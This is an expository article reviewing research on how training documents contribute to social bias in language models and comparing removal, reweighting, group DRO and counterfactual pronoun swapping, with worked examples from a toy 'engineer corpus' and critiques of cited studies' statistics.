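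Other evidence suggests that post-training changes what a model writes about a group more than what it has learned about it. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models with a kind of survey that social scientists use to measure prejudice, in which respondents rate invented people, such as job applicants or prospective tenants, whose attributes vary. The fine-tuned models tended to judge members of marginalised groups more favourably, sometimes reversing the biases of human respondents, but negative biases persisted in tasks that measured them less openly.

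Weeber and colleagues suspect that naming a group triggers the socially acceptable answers that models learn in post-training. They cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, which found little racial prejudice when the text stated a person's race but substantial bias when African American English signalled it, particularly in models fine-tuned with human feedback. The corpus may therefore appear to explain much less of a model's bias on a test that names the group than on one that doesn't.

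The preferences that Vo and colleagues studied, such as always naming the monarch butterfly, follow a similar pattern. OLMo 3 had a strong preference on 17.8% of prompts as a base model and on 51.5% after the last stage of post-training. But the share of prompts with a preference that persisted when the prompt was reworded rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%. If stereotypes behave the same way, most of the stable ones would come from the corpus, but this is a guess because none of the prompts concerned social groups.

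### A share that depends on the training procedure

If the same corpus yields different biases under different training, a document's share of the bias must depend on the training procedure. To see how much, suppose that a model trained on the engineer corpus amplifies the skew, so that odds of 4 to 1 in favour of "he" become 8 to 1. Suppose also that post-training can multiply the odds of "she" by 3, which is close to the effect in OLMo 3, or by 5, whatever the corpus contains.

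| Training | Share of "he" | Bias | Effect of one "he" sentence on the bias | Removal that would bring the model to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the corpus | 0.800 | +0.300 | +0.0002 | 600 "he" sentences |
| Amplifies the skew | 0.889 | +0.389 | +0.0002 | 600 "he" sentences |
| Multiplies the odds of "she" by 3 | 0.571 | +0.071 | +0.0003 | 200 "he" sentences |
| Multiplies the odds of "she" by 5 | 0.444 | −0.056 | +0.0003 | 40 "she" sentences |

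A "he" sentence pushes the model towards "he" by a similar amount in every row. But if a developer removed 600 "he" sentences to bring the base model to parity, and post-training then tripled the odds of "she", the share of "he" would fall to 0.25. In the last row, removing even one "he" sentence takes the model further from parity.

Amplification also makes it impossible to divide the bias neatly between the corpus and the model. In the second row, removing 600 "he" sentences eliminates the whole bias of 0.389, so their attributable fraction is 100%. Preventing the amplification instead would lower the bias to 0.300, so its attributable fraction is 23%. The two fractions sum to more than 100% because a balanced corpus has no imbalance to amplify.

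Someone who thinks documents can have a share of the bias may reply that the effect of any cause that acts through a mechanism depends on that mechanism. Smoking causes lung cancer through processes in the lungs, and a drug that blocked those processes would lower the fraction of cases due to smoking. Smoking is still the cause of the present cases, even though such a drug is possible. Similarly, a document has a definite average effect under a given training procedure, even if it would have a different one under another.

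This reply seems correct, and it defeats the argument that a document's effect is arbitrary or unreal. However, an estimate of smoking's effect stays useful for a long time because lungs work in much the same way from one decade to the next. Developers change their training procedures with almost every release, so an estimate of a document's effect may not apply to the next model trained on the same corpus. If a researcher calculated the estimate on a base model, it may not even apply to the finished version of that model. To find out how removing documents would change a chatbot's bias, a developer would have to repeat the pretraining without them, repeat the post-training, and then measure the bias.

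## What happens when stereotypical text is removed

A developer who traces a model's bias to particular documents can delete them before training the next model. The developer needs a rule for choosing which documents to delete, and the rules in use select very different text.

### What each rule can miss

Developers can select text for removal by content, deleting sentences that express a stereotype or an insult. Some use a list of banned words. Others use a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to recognise such sentences. Neither method would flag "The engineer said he would check the bridge", so the bias of the engineer corpus would stay at 0.30.

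A developer can instead delete every sentence that mentions a group, whatever its content. This should remove any explicit stereotype that names the group, but it also removes text that contradicts the stereotype. Deleting every sentence about a woman from the engineer corpus would leave only the 800 "he" sentences and raise the bias to 0.50. This rule also leaves in text that contributes to the stereotype without naming the group, such as the documents about engineers and voltage in the earlier example.

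Selecting documents by their estimated influence on a bias measure, as Brunet and colleagues did, can find inoffensive text and text that never names the group, but only if it affects the chosen measure. A ranking based on how often a model calls engineers "he" would miss text that leads the model to describe female engineers as less capable. The ranking also depends on the accuracy of the influence estimates, which are much less reliable for language models than for GloVe.

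### Removing stereotypes from Wikipedia

In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026) tested deletion by content and by mention on English Wikipedia for six groups: women, men, Black people, Caucasian people, Christians and Muslims. For each group, they made one copy without the sentences that a classifier flagged as stereotypical about that group, and another without any sentence that mentioned the group. In other copies, they swapped references to groups. They exchanged gender words such as "female" and "male" directly, and had a language model write the replacements for race and religion.

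They trained two small models on these copies, TinyBERT (14 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million). They did this both from scratch and by training an existing model further, which they call post-training. They repeated most of the experiments with 5% of the text. They measured bias mainly with StereoSet, where a score of 50 is neutral.

Deleting stereotypical text usually brought the target group's score closer to 50. Most of the other groups' scores also moved closer, but about a third moved further away. The table shows the results for pretraining on the full corpus.

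| Text deleted | Model | Target groups that moved closer to 50 | Scores for other groups that moved away from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged sentences | TinyBERT | 6 of 6 | 11 of 30 |
| Flagged sentences | GPT-2 | 6 of 6 | 10 of 30 |
| All mentions | TinyBERT | 4 of 6 | 10 of 30 |
| All mentions | GPT-2 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 30 |

The two failures were cases of overshooting. Deleting all mentions of men lowered TinyBERT's score for men from 51.80 to 45.87, and deleting all mentions of women lowered its score for women from 51.53 to 47.78.

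Deleting stereotypes about one group can change a model's scores for other groups in ways that are hard to predict. Deleting stereotypes about men raised TinyBERT's score for Black people from 53.17 to 56.51. Deleting stereotypes about women raised GPT-2's score for Muslims from 55.99 to 57.64 but lowered its score for Christians from 60.27 to 53.09. Its score for women, the intended target, fell only from 56.27 to 55.75.

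Comparing each model with the unmodified one probably exaggerates how well the deletions targeted particular groups. The baseline is a single model, and if by chance it had an unusually high score for some group, almost any retrained model would seem to improve on it. TinyBERT's score for Muslims fell from 64.28 to 61.14 when the researchers deleted stereotypes about Muslims, but it fell further, to 60.79, when they deleted stereotypes about men. The TinyBERT baseline for these experiments was the publicly released model, so other differences in training could also have affected the comparison.

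A fairer test compares deleting text about a group with deleting text about the other five. On average, deleting flagged sentences about a group left its score 0.8 points closer to 50 than deleting flagged sentences about another group did. The effect was clearer when all mentions were deleted, with a difference of 2.4 points. The classifier's errors may partly explain the weaker result for flagged sentences. Its precision and recall were both 98% on CrowS-Pairs, but stereotypes are much rarer in Wikipedia than there. If one Wikipedia sentence in 1,000 were stereotypical and the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, about 95% of the deleted sentences would not be stereotypical.

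Deleting all mentions of a group moved GPT-2's score for that group 3.7 points closer to 50 on average in pretraining, but only 0.6 points in post-training. Zheng and colleagues write that post-training generally reduced bias towards the target group more than pretraining did, but their GPT-2 figures show the opposite. One would expect this smaller effect in post-training if the existing model had already learned the associations from other text.

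Swapping gender terms gave the most encouraging result. When GPT-2 was trained from scratch on the swapped text, its scores fell for all six groups. The score fell from 56.27 to 52.91 for women and from 56.97 to 55.42 for men, but by less than 0.4 each for Black people, Caucasian people and Muslims. In post-training, the same swap no longer lowered every group's score. It raised the score for Christians from 60.32 to 62.70 and slightly raised the score for Caucasian people.

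To see whether side effects occur in larger models, Zheng and colleagues post-trained Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia without the sentences that mention women.

| Group | Llama-2-7B | After post-training without mentions of women |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 70.72 | 66.30 |
| Men | 65.48 | 65.01 |
| Black people | 64.14 | 65.43 |
| Caucasian people | 67.70 | 65.12 |
| Christians | 69.75 | 71.03 |
| Muslims | 59.50 | 55.50 |

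The score for women fell by 4.4 points, but the score for Muslims fell by almost as much, and the scores for Black people and Christians rose by about 1.3 points each. The comparison is with the original Llama model, not one post-trained on unmodified Wikipedia, so some or all of these changes could come from the extra training on encyclopedia articles rather than from deleting the mentions of women.

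### Side effects or training noise

Zheng and colleagues conclude that deleting stereotypes may redirect bias towards other groups. This is a reasonable worry, but they trained each model with only one random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data, and ran no significance tests on the bias scores. They describe their claims as directional trends.

In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) measured how much such scores vary by chance. They trained BERT five times at each of two sizes, changing only the random seed. For the smaller size, the standard deviation of the StereoSet score was 0.7 points for gender, 1.1 for race and 2.8 for religion. The standard deviation of the difference between two independently trained models is about 1.4 times as large, or 1.0, 1.6 and 4.0 points.

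By this measure, the 3.3-point rise in TinyBERT's score for Black people is about twice the typical difference between two runs, and several of the 120 comparisons would show a change that large by chance. The 7.2-point fall in GPT-2's score for Christians is less than twice the typical difference. Scores for single groups should be even noisier because they use only some of a category's test items, and religion had just 156 of the 4,226 items that Aribandi and colleagues used. The noise in BERT is only a rough guide to the noise in TinyBERT and GPT-2, but most of the side effects in pretraining are small enough to be noise. Post-training may be less noisy because every run starts from the same model.

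The results also depend on the benchmark. On CrowS-Pairs, all six TinyBERT models pretrained without flagged sentences scored worse overall than the original, at 57.7 to 59.7 compared with 54.4. Their overall StereoSet scores hardly changed. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) reports that crowdworkers confirmed 80% of a sample of its own items but only 62% of a sample from StereoSet. However, Aribandi and colleagues found that CrowS-Pairs scores varied much more between seeds than StereoSet scores did.

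Researchers disagree about what this variation means. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes with ten seeds each and found that gender bias scores varied widely. They suspect that poor benchmarks, with too few items or badly written ones, explain this better than real differences in bias. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) gives evidence of real differences. It retrained the part of the system that matches pronouns to people 25 more times for each of several BERT models, and one model still had a clearly different gender bias from another. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022), bias scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.60 between models trained with different seeds. More test items would reduce the noise if the benchmark is at fault, but only more training runs will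 help if the models really differ.

Repeating the pretraining could show which side effects are real. Given the variation Aribandi and colleagues measured, detecting a 1.3-point shift for race at two standard errors would take about six pretraining runs on each version of the corpus. Detecting the same shift for religion would take nearly 40. If the score for Christians still rose on average, deleting the text would have caused it. If the average change shrank towards zero with more runs, the original side effect was probably noise.

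Even a real side effect wouldn't show that documents interact. For example, the deleted sentences about women might have included favourable descriptions of Christian women, and losing those could raise the score for Christians without any interaction. To test for an interaction, researchers would need to compare the effects of deleting text about women, deleting text about Christians, and deleting both. Zheng and colleagues deleted text about only one group at a time.

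They argue that changes in the amount of stereotypical text can't fully explain the side effects. Swapping references to Black and Caucasian people shouldn't affect stereotypes about other groups, yet they report that it increased TinyBERT's bias towards Christians. However, their table shows that the bias score for Christians fell from 60.19 to 58.86. They also checked whether the models distributed attention between words differently, but found only small changes. The cause of any real side effects remains unknown.

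### Toxicity filters and minority groups

The evidence of side effects is stronger for filters that remove toxic (rude or hateful) language. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a large collection of web pages. They filtered the pages with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, at three levels of strictness, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.

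The strictest filter reduced the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 unprompted attempts from 16% to 4%, as measured by the same classifier. It also made the model worse at predicting text, raising its loss by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. The model's overall performance was similar to an unfiltered model's at less than a third of the size.

Filtering harmed the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it did worse on the sentences about women. It had predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans (3.46 versus 3.68), but filtering harmed its predictions about Hispanic Americans the most. Tweets in African American English were already harder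 to predict than tweets in White-aligned English (5.53 versus 4.77), and filtering widened that gap.

Filtering still benefited speakers of both dialects. Human raters' average toxicity score fell from 0.11 to 0.02 when the model continued tweets in African American English, and from 0.10 to 0.04 when it continued tweets in White-aligned English. These figures come from only 100 samples per dialect and model, but they suggest that a filter can make a model less toxic while making it worse at processing the language of minority groups.

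Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern when they reduced the toxicity of GPT-2 by further training or by steering its outputs, rather than by filtering pretraining data. One steering method multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim". With another method at its strongest setting, perplexity on African American English was almost 400 times as high as on White-aligned English, up from about three times.

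Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training data of toxicity classifiers. Many toxic comments are about minority groups, and annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. A classifier can therefore learn to treat the dialect, or the name of a group, as a sign of toxicity. Welbl and colleagues found that 30% of the high-scoring outputs from their most strictly filtered model contained the word "gay". They also found that human raters judged most of the highest-scoring outputs after strong filtering to be non-toxic.

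Recent audits suggest that filters still have this problem. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters in *Data Caricatures* and found that 13 were more likely to remove text in African American English than text in the English associated with White Americans. They also found that the word list used to filter C4 removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a dialect classifier had labelled as African American English. However, the classifier is unreliable, since human annotators found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts they checked.

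The word list removed some text that reinforced stereotypes, as its creators intended. But annotators still judged 24.5% of the remaining texts in the dialect to be stereotypical. They hardly agreed on which texts these were, so any filter for stereotypes would depend heavily on whose judgement it was based on.

Filters can also reduce the share of text about women. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to web pages that mention people listed in Wikidata. One common word list, which mostly targets sexual terms, removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Two filters that kept only pages resembling Wikipedia or other supposedly high-quality text had the opposite effect. One removed 33.1% of the mentions of Western women and 44.6% of those of Western men. A developer who used both kinds of filter could end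 up with a larger share of text about women, so the combined effect matters more than that of any one filter.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The same word list accounted for 76.8% of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filtered text in a sample of 500 sentences. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the figure for ordinary web text could be quite different.

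These audits still give developers reason to expect the uneven damage found in 2021, but none of them involved training a model on the filtered text, so they don't show how large the damage would be in a current model.

### When removal is the right tool

Deletion makes most sense for text that teaches instance harms, such as slurs and explicit claims that one group is inferior. A reader can recognise much of this text without estimating its influence on the model, and a developer can delete it without deciding how often a model should call an engineer "he". Any filter used to delete it still needs testing on harmless text by and about the groups it is meant to protect.

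Filtering also works better if the harmful behaviour comes from few documents. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering out text related to biological threats left models without the dangerous knowledge, even after later attempts to restore it. Filtering for toxicity has been less successful. The paper suggests that the difference arises because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus. A specific false claim about a small ethnic group may be similar, but a general tendency to insult people probably has many sources.

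Completely removing even explicit content may not be the best choice. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about one billion parameters on C4 with increasing amounts of added text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The added text made the models more toxic, but also better at recognising toxicity. When the researchers steered the models away from toxic language, those trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text became less toxic than those trained on none. This is a reason to test a filter's effect on the finished model, but it is not much help to someone releasing a base model that others will use without such steering.

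## Reweighting or rewriting the corpus, compared with removal

Deleting documents until the engineer corpus reaches parity would remove 600 of its 1,000. Reweighting instead keeps every document but changes how much each one counts, and rewriting changes the words in some of them.

### Weighting documents to match a target

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the corpus, so every document counts equally. Weighted training multiplies each document's loss by a weight:

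weighted loss = sum over all documents z of (weight of z × L(z, θ))

A common way to set the weights (Kamiran and Calders, 2012) is to divide the share of the data a group should have by the share it has. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) uses a version of this to train classifiers that detect biased text. One set of weights balances the demographic categories, and another balances biased and unbiased examples. All the weights come from counts in the training data, so the method doesn't need influence estimates.

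Suppose the developer wants the two pronouns to have equal shares of the engineer corpus. Each "he" sentence gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and each "she" sentence gets 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. Only the ratio matters, so the developer can instead leave the "he" sentences at 1 and give each "she" sentence a weight of 4. Both groups then have a total weight of 800, and the bias falls from 0.30 to zero, as it does when the developer deletes 600 "he" sentences.

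The two methods differ in how much information they preserve. Survey statisticians measure this with Kish's effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The reweighted corpus has an effective sample size of 1,600² ÷ (800 × 1² + 200 × 4²) = 2,560,000 ÷ 4,000 = 640. An average over it is about as noisy as an average over 640 equally weighted documents. Removal is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1, and it leaves an effective sample size of 400.

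Removal leaves 200 different sentences about male engineers and 200 about female engineers, while reweighting leaves 800 about men and 200 about women. Reweighting therefore keeps more information about men than removal does, but no more about women.

Giving each "she" sentence a weight of 4 also makes the model more likely to memorise it, because the effect is much the same as showing the model that sentence four times. If the sentences describe real people, the privacy risk falls mainly on the women. *Pythia* cites earlier evidence that models memorise less of their training text when developers remove duplicates from it. In its own tests, a second pass over part of the deduplicated corpus didn't lower benchmark scores, so a little repetition doesn't seem to harm general performance.

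Reweighting can also spread a narrow portrayal. Suppose 50 of the 200 "she" sentences mention that the engineer is the only woman on her team. Those 50 make up 5% of the original corpus but 12.5% of the reweighted one. The model would include this detail in the same share of its descriptions of female engineers as before, but it would write about them more often and so repeat the detail more often.

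These drawbacks grow quickly when a group is rare. If the corpus had 990 "he" sentences and 10 "she" sentences, each "she" sentence would need a weight of 99 to reach parity, and the effective sample size would fall to about 40. If the corpus had no "she" sentences, reweighting could not produce parity.

Reweighting is also difficult because many documents mention several groups. Giving more weight to an article about a female engineer also gives more weight to any female secretary it mentions. A developer can look for weights that meet several targets at once, but each added target tends to make the weights more uneven and the effective sample smaller.

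Reweighting can also have side effects. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) tested it on logistic regression classifiers. Reweighting raised the rate of positive predictions for groups where the predicted event was less common but lowered it for groups where the event was more common, with the largest drops in small groups. These classifiers are not language models, but the result is a reason to measure the effect on every group, not just the one a developer wants to help.

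### Weights based on document scores

A developer can also base the weights on each document's estimated contribution to the bias. *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* does this with the scores that Brunet and colleagues devised. It multiplies document k's word counts by:

weight of k = 1 − (differential bias of k)

The method gives slightly less weight to documents that add to the bias and slightly more to those that reduce it, without removing any. Its name comes from the historian's practice of judging how far to trust a source. It combines two views of attribution by scoring documents individually but acting on the whole corpus.

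On Simple English Wikipedia, the method modestly lowered both WEAT scores, averaged over ten trials. The score for science and arts fell 20%, from 0.577 to 0.461, and the score for instruments and weapons fell 7%, from 1.04 to 0.964. Accuracy on the analogy test stayed at about 35%. Brunet and colleagues measured a starting score of 0.96 for science and arts on a corpus with the same number of articles. The difference between the two studies' starting scores is more than three times the larger reduction.

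The experiment replaced the vectors of the test's words with those the influence formula predicted, rather than retraining the embedding on the weighted counts. The results show that the method can adjust an embedding's score, but they are weaker evidence about what training on a reweighted corpus would do. The weights are also specific to one measure, so a developer has to recalculate them for every kind of bias.

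The engineer corpus shows why the size of the weights matters. The scores of 0.0002 and −0.0008 give weights of 0.9998 and 1.0008, which lower the bias only from 0.3000 to 0.2998. If the developer multiplies the scores by 1,875, the weights become 0.625 and 2.5, and the bias disappears. Counting pronouns and weighting the documents to match group proportions gives the same weights, so in this corpus the two methods produce the same weighted text if the developer chooses the right multiplier.

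### Raising the weight of the worst-served group

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) adjusts the weights during training, so the developer doesn't have to set a target share. In group DRO, the developer divides the text into groups and trains the model to minimise the highest average loss of any group. Each training step gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, updates the parameters and measures the losses again.

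When the model writes "he" 80% of the time, its loss is 0.22 on "he" sentences and 1.61 on "she" sentences. Group DRO therefore raises the weight of the "she" sentences until the two losses are equal. Both losses are then 0.69, the model writes "he" half the time, and each "she" sentence has four times the weight of a "he" sentence. But the average loss on the original corpus rises from 0.50 to 0.69.

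Group DRO aims to predict the two groups equally well, rather than to mention them equally often. It reaches parity here only because the two kinds of sentence are equally predictable apart from the pronoun. If the "she" sentences also contained unusual names that added 0.5 to their loss whatever the model did, training would have to lower the share of "he" to 0.38 to equalise the losses.

Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, tested several kinds of DRO on BERT and three related models. They trained each model further on 157,076 template sentences about gender, race and religion, in which the word for the person was hidden. In their own method, RobustDebias, a small network sorts the sentences into groups, with extra weight for kinds of bias that are rare in the data. Training then concentrates on the sentences in each group that the model predicts worst. The table shows the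 StereoSet scores, where 50 is neutral.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | RobustDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.15 | 59.75 | 52.25 |
| RoBERTa | 65.13 | 58.61 | 54.91 |
| DistilBERT | 59.15 | 58.76 | 53.78 |
| ALBERT | 62.35 | 60.59 | 55.92 |

Group DRO did little for three of the four models, and the choice of groups may explain this. Gandhi and colleagues grouped sentences by topic, so that one group was about gender and another about religion. Equalising the losses between these groups doesn't directly affect whether a model prefers "he" to "she". The formula they print for group DRO also weights each group's loss by the group's frequency, which gives the ordinary average. The large change in RoBERTa suggests that their code didn't follow this formula.

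RobustDebias had much better scores, but they worsened when sentences about body type, age and ability were added to the training data. BERT's StereoSet score rose from 52.25 to 56.46, and its CrowS-Pairs score for religion rose from 50.89 to 62.86. It is hard to judge how much of this is noise, because the main text describes a single fine-tuning run for each method while the appendix describes an average over five seeds. The experiments covered only fine-tuning of encoder models, which fill in missing words rather than write continuous text, and they treated gender as binary.

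### Swapping and adding text

Counterfactual data augmentation rewrites the training text instead of reweighting it. A program swaps each gendered word for its counterpart, and the model is then trained on the result. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions, which have different effects on the engineer corpus.

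| Version | "He" sentences | "She" sentences | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided: use only the swapped sentences | 200 | 800 | −0.30 |
| Two-sided: use the original and swapped sentences | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Substitution: swap each sentence with probability one half | About 500 | About 500 | About 0 |

Developers normally use the one-sided version to further train a model that has already seen the original text. This can offset the original skew, but it can also overcorrect if recent text influences the model more than earlier text.

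Swapping has an advantage over both removal and reweighting when the corpus lacks text about a group. The two-sided version gives the model 1,000 different sentences about female engineers, although the original corpus had only 200. It also describes women in the same range of ways as men, so narrow portrayals are less of a problem.

A small amount of swapped text can have a large effect on a narrow measure of bias. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, trained BERT further on fewer than 7,000 news sentences, half of them swapped. They compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences such as "[blank] dreams of being a good engineer", using 60 occupations and 51 sentence patterns. On average, the favoured pronoun was about 2.4 times as likely as the other before this training and about 1.06 times afterwards.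 Five runs with different seeds gave similar results.

However, Hossain and colleagues chose training sentences that mentioned the same 60 occupations as the test, so the result shows that swapping works for the targeted words, but not that the model became less biased about other jobs. They also trained a separate model for each pair of terms, such as "he" and "she" or "his" and "her".

The swapped text can be false or awkward. One of their examples changes Timothy Geithner, a former US treasury secretary, to "Cynthia Geithner" and includes the phrase "give this feminine some tips". A model trained on many such sentences may learn more balanced pronouns but also worse English and wrong facts.

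Parihar and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by having a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. They then discarded the 30% of rewrites whose meaning was most uncertain to the smaller model they were training. The table gives their results for the gender items of StereoSet. The language score is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a meaningful word to an unrelated one.

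| Model | Training | Stereotype score (50 is neutral) | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 59.95 | 79.87 |
| BERT | Plain swapping | 58.55 | 68.41 |
| BERT | Swapping with context | 57.75 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2 | None | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2 | Plain swapping | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2 | Swapping with context | 56.13 | 75.25 |

The added context prevented most of the damage to the language score. It had less effect on bias, improving on plain swapping by 0.8 points for BERT and 1.2 for GPT-2, and differences this small could be noise. BERT's stereotype score also remained much closer to its starting point than to 50.

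The larger model may introduce new biases when it adds context. For example, if it tends to mention the husbands of female engineers but the technical work of male engineers, the rewritten text will contain a new stereotype even if its pronouns are balanced. Having the larger model also rewrite the original sentences without swapping gender would help separate the effect of its wording from the effect of the swap.

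Parihar and colleagues swapped only binary gender. Other attributes are harder to swap. For example, if a program changes "Muslim" to "Christian" in a sentence about a Muslim woman fasting during Ramadan, the result is implausible. Swapping one attribute at a time can also leave stereotypes about groups defined by more than one attribute, such as Black women, largely intact.

### Swapping pronouns late in pretraining

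Most of the experiments above adjusted a finished model with a small amount of extra text. Two studies instead changed the pronouns in the pretraining corpus and repeated part of pretraining, which gives better evidence about where a bias comes from.

The earlier study, *Pythia*, went back to a point 21 billion tokens before the end of training for models of 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. It then repeated the last 7% of training with the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it also did this for the last 21%, or 63 billion tokens.

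On WinoBias, the researchers had each model choose which of two pronouns could replace an occupation in a sentence. They scored it by how often it chose the stereotypical one, with 1 meaning always and 0.5 meaning no bias. The swap lowered the score at every model size, and the largest model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. The share of stereotypical choices on the gender items of CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models. The researchers plotted these changes without giving exact figures.

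The swap barely hurt the models' performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from a longer passage. This is a clear advantage over deleting the text, since the models were still trained on nearly all of its content.

The fall on WinoBias is a little hard to interpret, because a model that always chose the feminine pronoun would score about 0.5 if half the questions had a feminine stereotypical answer, despite its heavy skew towards women. The swap ran in only one direction, so it could well have caused such a skew. A general preference for "her" would not by itself explain why the largest model fell below 0.5. Unless the questions were unevenly split between feminine and masculine stereotypical answers, that model's links between pronouns and particular occupations must also have changed.

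The timing of the swap probably matters too. If every sentence in the engineer corpus counted equally, changing "he" to "she" in 7% of the text would lower the share of "he" only from 80% to about 74%. A reversal after such a small change suggests that the last part of training influences the model more than its length would imply, although the largest model may have started close to neutral. A developer therefore can't infer from this result how far the same swap would shift a model if the changed text were spread throughout training.

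### Swapping pronouns near particular professions

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a narrower change, swapping pronouns only in documents that mentioned certain professions. They worked with OLMo 2 models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

Nadkarni and colleagues began with the 783 sentence pairs in WinoBias. One pair consists of "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he". The model had to identify which person the pronoun referred to. They selected the pairs that the model got right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't. They then searched a stretch of the training text for documents that mentioned the professions in these pairs, changed the stereotypical pronouns in those documents to the opposite gender, and repeated that stretch of training on the edited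 text.

| Bias to reduce | Model | Training steps repeated | Sentence pairs tested | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards men | 1 billion | 5,500 to 6,000 | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Towards men | 7 billion | 2,000 to 2,150 | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| Towards women | 1 billion | 5,500 to 6,000 | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Towards women | 7 billion | 2,000 to 2,150 | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

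The study measured bias as the model's accuracy on the stereotypical sentences minus its accuracy on the others. Bias fell in all four cases, most clearly in the smaller model, which was more biased to begin with. Like the earlier study, this one charts the changes without giving their values.

The selection of sentences could have produced a false improvement. By design, the model started with a perfect score on the stereotypical sentences and zero on the others, so any random change would reduce the gap. Nadkarni and colleagues found that even exact repeats of the training gave different results, which they attribute to dividing the work among many processors. They therefore repeated the training three times on the changed text and also repeated it on the original text. The bias was lower with the changed text, so the selection of sentences doesn't explain the whole reduction.

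This is good evidence that the pronouns in a defined class of documents contribute to a stereotype. The swap changed less than 1% of the tokens and left the order unchanged. It didn't require the pronoun to refer to the person with the profession, so many of the changed pronouns must have referred to somebody else. A more precise swap might achieve the same reduction with fewer changes.

The results are less informative about finished models because the researchers intervened very early in training, and later training on unmodified text might undo the effect. The tests on the larger model used only 18 sentence pairs, so a different answer on one pair changes the measured bias by more than 5 percentage points. The larger model also trained on the changed text for only 150 steps, compared with 500 for the smaller one, so its weaker response may have nothing to do with its size.

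### Choosing between removal and its alternatives

Removal makes most sense when a few documents cause most of the harm and their effects are roughly additive. The developer then loses little text and can predict the result from the documents' scores. Reweighting or rewriting is better when the effect is spread over many documents, when those documents duplicate each other's effects, or when the bias comes from missing text.

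A developer can tell which case applies by removing half of the suspected documents before removing them all. In the engineer corpus, removing half of the 600 "he" sentences reduces bias only 29% as much as removing all 600. Because this is less than half, it shows that the remaining "he" sentences partly made up for the missing ones, so the developer should consider reweighting.

Removal can still be a good option when the effects of documents are not additive. In the voltage example, removing either of the two kinds of text eliminates the bias, so the developer can remove whichever kind makes up less of the corpus or is less useful.

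When a corpus has too little text of some kind, the choice between reweighting and rewriting depends on how much there is. The 200 "she" sentences in the engineer corpus are enough to make reweighting reasonable. With only 10, it would be better to swap pronouns in some of the "he" sentences or, ideally, to find new text about women engineers. New text avoids both the repetition that comes with large weights and the false sentences that swapping can produce.

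Whichever method a developer chooses, they should train several models on the original corpus and several on the changed one, then test them with words that played no part in choosing the documents or weights. The tests should also include groups that nobody targeted, since deletion and reweighting can both affect them. The developer should repeat the tests after post-training, which can push a balanced base model past parity.

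The evidence for removing concentrated text comes mainly from GloVe, where deleting 1,000 newspaper articles reversed a measured bias. Nadkarni and colleagues provide some evidence that many documents must be removed when sources are redundant, although they studied facts rather than stereotypes. They tried to stop OLMo 2 from learning facts such as the capital of France by replacing the documents that mentioned both the country and the city. These were 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents in a stretch of training. Accuracy on the targeted facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if the model had always given the most common answer. To prevent the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either the country or the city, which was 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts changed very little.

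They also tested the effect of supplying missing text. For science questions that the 7-billion-parameter model would normally have learned slightly later, they moved relevant documents to an earlier point in training. Accuracy on these questions at that point rose from 11.9% to 59.4%. If stereotypes respond in the same way, adding text about an under-represented group should reduce them, but this experiment didn't test that.

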